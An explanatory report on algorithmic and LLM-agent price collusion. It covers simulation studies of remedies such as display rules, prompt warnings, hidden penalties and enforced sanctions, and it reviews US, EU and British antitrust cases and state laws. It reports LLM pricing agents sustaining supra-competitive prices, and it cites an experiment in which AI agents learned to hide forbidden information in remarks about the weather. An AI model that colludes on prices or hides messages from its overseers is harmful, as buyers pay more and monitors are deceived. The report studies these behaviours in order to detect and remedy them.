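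The simplest rule is to show buyers only the cheapest seller. Suppose a platform applies this rule to Calvano and colleagues' two sellers, both charge 1.80, and the platform picks one at random each period. Each seller then earns 0.276 per period on average. A seller who charges slightly less is certain to be shown and earns 0.552, but if its rival responds with a permanent price war, later profits fall to about zero. Keeping the price high is therefore still more profitable if the discount factor is above 0.276 ÷ 0.552, or 0.50. The rule raises this threshold from 0.39, but patient sellers can still sustain high prices.

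A stronger rule also lets the seller that cut its price keep its place in later periods, unless it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. If it cuts to 1.70 and stays there, it earns 0.54 a period, about twice as much as before, and its rival cannot easily punish it. Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learning sellers suggest that buyers and the platform can both gain, but that this may require a rule that considers past behaviour and treats sellers unequally.

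The lower price comes with less choice for buyers. In this market, hiding one of two equally priced products harms buyers as much as a price increase of 0.17. With only one seller on display, the price would have to fall below 1.75 before buyers were better off than with both products available at the full monopoly price of 1.925.

Other researchers let a program search for the display rule. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), the platform looks for the rule that leaves buyers best off after Q-learning sellers have adapted to it. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) makes this harder by requiring one rule that works for sellers with different costs, although the platform sees only their prices. It again finds a trade-off between lower prices and variety. Each candidate rule also requires retraining the simulated sellers, which a platform could not do with real merchants.

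### Prompts, penalties and an extra seller

The easiest remedy for LLM agents is to change their instructions. The CMA advises firms to consider testing prompts with different wordings and adding an explicit constraint against collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning against collusion with two other measures. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, with seven runs for each combination.

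| Measure | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, volume prompt | Nash price | Runs above Nash, profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the gap between the price and the Nash level, and the penalty removed most of it. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and took about 5% of gross profit by the end of the profit-prompt runs. Agents saw only that their profits were lower, and their notes gave no clear sign that they knew why. A real authority could not easily copy the penalty, because its formula uses the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the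 simulated demand.

The third seller had the largest effect, even though it drew its prices at random from around 1.47 and did not try to undercut anyone. Part of the fall in prices comes from ordinary competition with a third product, which also lowers the Nash price in that row. Prices fell below even this lower Nash price, and Garra warns that such pressure may be excessive. Someone would also have to supply the extra seller with real goods.

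### Training agents to keep a market stable

Karten and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, sellers who undercut one another into bankruptcy. They wrote a prompt instructing a seller to act as a "stabilising firm" that keeps its price above its costs, doesn't follow rivals' price cuts and reviews its own most successful days. When buyers compared three sellers, the share of Gemini sellers that went bankrupt fell from 87% to 7% if all five sellers used the prompt, but stayed above 80% if only three did.

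They then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, against untrained copies of itself. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Survival also rose among firms without the stabilising prompt, from zero to 68%.

This remedy could make prices too high. Prices settled near 2.00, although each unit cost about 1.33, including overheads, when five firms shared the sales. Karten and colleagues' overall score rewards survival, stable prices and profit but does not count what buyers pay, so a cartel would do well on those parts. An instruction to ignore rivals' price cuts is useful in a ruinous price war, but elsewhere it is an instruction not to compete.

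### Rules that carry sanctions

A written ban may fail because the agent faces no penalty for breaking it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with rules that a separate program enforced. The study used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms made the same two products, and the concern was that each would take over one product.

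The enforced rules formed a "governance graph", a published list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it between them:

1. A firm starts as active. A monitoring program checks every round whether production has become too concentrated or the firms too specialised.
2. If it has, the firm gets a warning.
3. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round.
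4. As a last resort, the firm has to stop producing for several rounds.
5. A firm that changes its behaviour can return to the active state.

The agents received notices of their status each round. In theory, the rules deter a firm if the chance of a sanction times its cost is at least the gain from coordinating. For example, if dividing the market earns a firm an extra 400 and the chance of a sanction is 50%, the sanction must cost at least 800.

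| 90 runs for each set of rules | Average severity of market division (0 to 4) | Runs in the most severe category |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring with sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

Enforcement reduced market division in all six combinations of models. The written ban lowered severity from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing market, however, a plain instruction not to collude brought GPT-5 Mini's prices down almost to cost, so a ban that works in one market may not work in another.

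The success of the sanctions shown in the table is hard to interpret because the monitoring program and the severity score use the same measures of concentration and specialisation. Agents could improve their score by spreading production more evenly, whether or not buyers gained. In the earlier study that this experiment replicates, one firm often made about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. With that study's demand and cost figures, this split gives a price of 57.50, whereas competition would give 63.33. Market division can therefore coincide with lower prices, so punishing it might not help buyers. Profits fell 16% under the enforced rules, but the fines may account for part of that.

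### Limits on speed and on rivals' prices

A regulator could require all sellers to set prices at the same time, such as once a day at noon. This would remove the advantage of a fast seller over a slow one, which keeps prices about 5% higher in Brown and MacKay's fitted model. With daily pricing, the 850,000 periods that Q-learning needs to reach coordinated prices would also take more than 2,300 years. LLM agents that need a few hundred periods would still reach them within a year.

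Limiting firms to one price change a day would do little to stop patient firms from punishing price cuts. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year values tomorrow's profit at 0.9997 of today's, so a price war that starts tomorrow deters it almost as well as one that starts in a minute. The limit also delays price cuts when costs fall and makes rivals' prices easier to follow. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to keep each price for 24 hours. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) found that stations in Perth still learned to raise prices together, with BP leading. People rather than algorithms set those prices, and the study does not show that the rule caused the coordination.

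Another option is to forbid programs to use rivals' prices. Simulated prices were lower when Q-learning agents had no memory of past prices, and when only one of two LLM agents could see the other's prices. But a ban would also stop repricing tools from undercutting rivals, which is how they initially lowered prices on Amazon. It could even raise prices, because sellers who ignore their rivals can misread demand and drift up to the cartel price.

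### Matching the measure to the cause

An authority that doesn't know why prices are high needs measures that work against several possible causes. The entries below combine the simulation results with the reasoning above. Few of these measures have been tested directly against each cause.

| Measure | High prices that punishment enforces | High prices from other causes | Use outside simulation |
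|---|---|---|---|
| Price screening | can flag them | can flag them, but cannot identify the cause | yes, by the CMA |
| Regret test | works if the auditor knows costs well | works for learning errors and for sellers who never react | not yet |
| Strategy graph | works for simple, frozen programs | not designed for them | not yet |
| Reading agents' reasoning | unreliable | unreliable | no results |
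| Lasting reward for price cuts | removes the punishment | helps if sellers discover the reward | no test of this rule |
| Changed prompts | uncertain | depends on the model and market | the CMA recommends it, without results |
| Monitoring with sanctions | should work if it measures the right harm | same condition | not for LLM agents |
| Equal repricing times | little effect on patient sellers | removes the effect of unequal speed | petrol in Western Australia |
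| No use of rivals' prices | makes punishment harder | may worsen errors about demand | no results |

Of the newer methods, the regret test is the closest to practical use. Chassang and colleagues applied a related test to real bids in procurement auctions, where the auction rules and all the bids are known. Such a test is harder to apply to an ordinary shop, whose records don't include its rivals' prices or the sales it would have made at a different price.

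## Which algorithmic pricing does the law reach?

A seller can fail a regret test without breaking any law. Competition law in the US, the EU and Britain mostly leaves sellers free to charge high prices, but forbids competitors from coordinating them. A court therefore has to ask how the prices came about as well as how high they are.

### Why high prices are not enough

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that plaintiffs must show some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". EU and British law also cover "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without making a full agreement.

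Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts, and both stay above the competitive price. This is usually lawful because they have not agreed to do it. Similar prices can also result from similar costs, and judges do not want to punish firms for independent decisions.

Finding a remedy for such pricing is also a problem. *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* (Fisher, 2026) recounts the argument of Donald Turner, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, that a judge cannot order a filling station to ignore a rival's posted price across the road and is badly placed to decide what a reasonable price would be.

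Plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement therefore need "plus factors" in addition to parallel prices. These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting independently, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal *per se*, so nobody has to prove it did harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits.

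A contract between a hotel and its software supplier normally falls under the rule of reason. If several hotels use the supplier to coordinate with one another, lawyers call the supplier the hub and the hotels the spokes. A *per se* case requires an agreement among the hotels, called the rim.

### People agree and software carries it out

The poster sellers in the CMA's 2016 case, Trod and GB Eye, are the simplest example, because their software only carried out an agreement they had already made. If each seller had independently set its software to match the other's prices, the prices might have been identical and the case much harder.

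Software can make such agreements easier to prove. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the Justice Department, said in May 2026 that pricing tools leave a growing trail of logs, records and timestamps, according to an article on Mondaq.

### Rivals share a pricing provider: RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that it pooled confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents and pushed landlords to accept the recommendations. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represents a defendant in related private litigation, notes that the department closed a parallel criminal investigation without taking action.

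Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes the settlement the department proposed in November 2025. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate a landlord's rents. It would also have to change features that encourage landlords to accept its recommendations or that favour increases over decreases. It could still train its model on lease data that were at least 12 months old and, according to the Mondaq article, identified no area smaller than a state. For example, the software could learn from old leases how rents in Arizona vary by season, but it could not use the number of apartments empty today in the building next door.

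The settlement does not establish that RealPage broke the law, and the states that had sued did not join it. By November 2026, a federal court had allowed a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The Justice Department had proposed a settlement with another large landlord, after similar ones with Cortland, Greystar and LivCor in 2025. The District of Columbia had reached more settlements in its own case.

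Courts disagree about how to judge such arrangements. In the private lawsuits against RealPage, a Tennessee court rejected *per se* treatment because judges had little experience with pricing algorithms. A court in Washington state, hearing a case about rival software from Yardi, said that new technology doesn't change the treatment of price fixing. Without *per se* treatment, the rule of reason applies, and renters must also prove that the arrangement harmed competition. That is difficult, as the rent studies illustrate. They found signs of coordination but could not show how it arose.

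### Two hotel cases with the same software

The two federal appeals rulings on shared pricing software both concern casino-hotels that used products from one vendor, Cendyn. Both came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask whether they support a plausible case.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by hotel guests in Las Vegas. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) wrote that the hotels would undoubtedly have broken the law by agreeing among themselves to follow Cendyn's price recommendations. But the guests had abandoned that claim on appeal and argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, had raised prices. Bea found nothing in the licences that restricted how the hotels competed, since they didn't have to accept the recommended prices. The guests had also not alleged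 that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests in Atlantic City. These guests alleged that:

- each hotel continuously sent Cendyn confidential prices and occupancy figures
- the software used this data to recommend prices to the hotel's competitors
- every hotel knew that the others were doing the same
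- hotels could override a price only in special circumstances, and Cendyn scored them on how often they did so

Room revenue rose by about 22% between 2017 and 2019 while occupancy fell by 8%. The judges found this suspicious because casino-hotels earn much of their money from gambling, so they also lose a gambler when a room is empty. They wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. State reports that they cite show gambling's share of revenue falling from about 72% to 55% in those two years. That drop may be another explanation, since it might have given hotels less reason to sell rooms cheaply.

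No federal appeals court had let such a claim proceed before, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The court has since refused to reconsider its decision (Santoni, *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, 2026). The guests still have to prove their allegations.

### Which facts separate the outcomes?

The main difference between the two hotel cases is the allegation about pooled confidential data. In both, hotels could override the recommendations and, according to the plaintiffs, accepted 90% of them, so those facts cannot explain the different results. The rulings also conflict less than they seem to, because the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another.

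The lower-court cases that Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini describe show that pooled data alone may not be enough.

| Case | Confidential data from competitors | Recommended prices | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas hotels (Cendyn) | no pooling alleged | yes | dismissed |
| Atlantic City hotels (Cendyn) | pooled, allegedly | yes | may proceed |
| Apartment rents (Yardi) | pooled, allegedly | yes | may proceed |
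| Payments to doctors outside insurers' networks (MultiPlan) | exchanged, allegedly | yes | may proceed |
| Mobile-home lots (Datacomp) | distributed, allegedly | no | dismissed |

Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that plaintiffs can proceed if they allege that the software pools confidential data to recommend prices. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that judges are more likely to infer an agreement if each firm knew that its data influenced its competitors' recommended prices.

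The case against firms is stronger if they delegate pricing decisions, but they can still be liable if they keep the final say. The Third Circuit relied on an old rule that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. But the judges said a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely ignored the algorithm's recommendations.

They also quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The test is useful for shared providers, but many pricing algorithms involve no such intermediary. It also offers little guidance on providers that use only public prices. Such a provider could still raise prices by maximising its clients'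 joint profit, and plaintiffs would have less evidence that the clients had agreed to it.

### Rules that react to public prices

Suppose two Amazon sellers each set their own repricing software to start at $20 and match any price cut. The sellers have never communicated, and the software reads only prices that every shopper can see. These pricing rules may discourage both sellers from undercutting each other, but they are probably legal in the US because each seller chose its rule alone.

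The case would change if one seller sent the other its settings and suggested copying them. A vendor could create similar evidence by promoting the rule to both sellers, as was done through the dashboard in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment. A court might treat such a message much as the Third Circuit treated an allegation that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

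In Britain, the CMA says it can also carry out a market investigation and remedy coordination without establishing that the businesses reached any common understanding. It can then change how the market works from then on.

### Agents that learn high prices by themselves

The hardest case is one in which nobody planned the high prices. Suppose two sellers independently each give their own LLM agent the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiment, and prices settle near the monopoly level. Neither seller chose a matching rule or knows what the other's agent will do. If both agents use the same commercial model, the sellers share a supplier, but the Las Vegas ruling suggests that this is not enough for liability unless the supplier pools their data or the sellers agree with each other.

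A criminal conviction would be even harder to get, because US prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that people knowingly agreed to fix prices. According to the Mondaq article, Glad looks for this intent in people's decision to contribute to a pricing system and rely on it. That approach fits a landlord who knowingly sends data to a shared system, but not a seller whose agent reads public prices and learns to avoid price wars.

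Paul Weiss, another law firm, reads the CMA's position as making businesses fully accountable for what their algorithms do. But this accountability matters only if the same actions would be illegal for a person, and a manager may lawfully decide not to start a price war.

The legal question is different for agents that send each other messages, because managers who arranged prices by message would be breaking the law. None of the American cases above involved such agents. Their messages might also be hard to recognise. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share information learned to hide it in remarks about the weather.

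### What state laws add

California's AB 325 defines a "common pricing algorithm" as "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology", that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data "to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price or commercial term". Morrison Foerster notes that the definition includes public data and applies to every industry. Read literally, the definition covers an ordinary Amazon repricer that two sellers rent.

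A repricer can meet the definition and still be legal. AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an illegal conspiracy, and separately prohibits coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Wilson Sonsini's description of the law as a codification of existing antitrust law is therefore closer than Morrison Foerster's statement that it "outlaws" the use of such algorithms. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer need to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action.

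New York and Connecticut have targeted rents.

| Law | In force since | Applies to | Includes competitors' public data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, amended Donnelly Act | 15 December 2025 | rents and lease terms | yes |
| California, AB 325 | 1 January 2026 | all industries | yes |
| Connecticut Antitrust Act | 1 January 2026 | rents and occupancy levels | no |

New York bars landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse current or past information from multiple landlords. As Morrison Foerster describe it, the ban could extend to an agent that only reads neighbours' advertised rents, so it may cover some learning agents that federal law does not. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The company had earlier brought a similar free-speech challenge against a ban in Berkeley, California, and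 the city postponed it in response.

State laws may also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal authorities to identify and challenge state laws that conflict with national AI policy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the order could extend to state laws on pricing algorithms.

### What the enforcers are doing

The US Justice Department treats algorithmic pricing as a new way to commit an existing offence. In September 2026, Glad advised companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go", and whether confidential information from competitors influences prices. He urged firms that suspect a violation to report it before finishing their own investigations. His advice mainly addresses shared providers, where there is data to trace.

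A senior European Commission official confirmed in July 2025 that the Commission was looking at several cases of algorithmic pricing, but Paul Weiss reports that it has kept those investigations confidential. The Commission is also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion.

The CMA opened its first substantial case of this kind on 2 March 2026, an investigation into whether hotels shared information through an algorithm. Its guidance warns that a British firm may break the law if it can reasonably expect an algorithm's recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it so. On this point the guidance is stricter than the American rulings. In the US, an exchange of information between competitors is not automatically illegal, though it can help prove a price-fixing agreement. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024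 also lets the CMA test algorithms directly.

Germany's competition authority prohibited Amazon from using algorithms to influence the prices of independent sellers, on the ground that this abused a dominant position. Laws against such abuse can apply without an agreement between firms, but not to two small sellers when neither dominates a market.

### Should the law change?

Some reformers want to ban certain algorithms, whether or not firms agreed to use them. The economist Joseph Harrington argued for this in 2018. A court cannot observe why a manager kept a price high, but it can test whether a program would punish a price cut. It is hard to write a ban that covers the right programs. In Brown and MacKay's example, the pricing rule that produces cartel prices responds less to a rival's price cut than a competitive rule would, so a ban on strong reactions would miss it. The technical tests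 are also least developed for LLM agents.

Fisher, senior counsel at the American Antitrust Institute, would widen the meaning of agreement. He revives an argument by the judge Richard Posner that a price increase is an implicit offer, which competitors accept when they match it. Turner objected that courts had no workable remedy. Fisher answers that a court can now order competitors to stop using a shared pricing algorithm without having to set a price. That remedy works for Cendyn or RealPage, but not for two sellers with separate agents, who share no tool that a court could ban. The institute also criticises the Las Vegas ruling in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, arguing that the judges created a new category of agreements that escape the rule of reason.

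A third proposal would make firms liable for the prices their agents produce. The firm chooses the agent's goal and prompt, can test it beforehand, and keeps the extra profit, while buyers can do none of this. But the result also depends on the competitors' agents. In Lee's experiments, DeepSeek sellers with the same instructions earned far more when competing with Gemini sellers than with each other. A court would have to decide whether a seller is at fault because its competitor prices high.

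The fines would also have to be large. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, monopoly pricing adds about 0.115 to a seller's profit each period, or 16% of its revenue. If the authority caught one in four sellers who priced this way, a fine would need to be about 65% of the revenue from the affected sales to remove the expected gain. British fines are capped at 10% of a firm's annual turnover, which is less than one year's gain for a seller with only this product. Lawsuits for damages could add to the penalty.

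Defenders of current law worry that stricter rules could punish ordinary competition. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels in court, argues that automating a lawful activity does not make it unlawful. It asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that use the same formulas in a spreadsheet would also be breaking the law. US plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a vague rule could discourage firms from buying useful software.

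Gardner and Londoño (2026) make a related case in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They argue that pricing software helps small firms compete, that existing law could deal with RealPage, and that governments should make it easier for new competitors to enter markets. They note that simulated collusion weakens when sellers can enter and leave, though Calvano and colleagues' agents still earned more than the competitive profit. RealPage is also a poor test of whether existing law is sufficient for learning agents, because the Justice Department had a shared provider to sue and confidential data to trace in that case.
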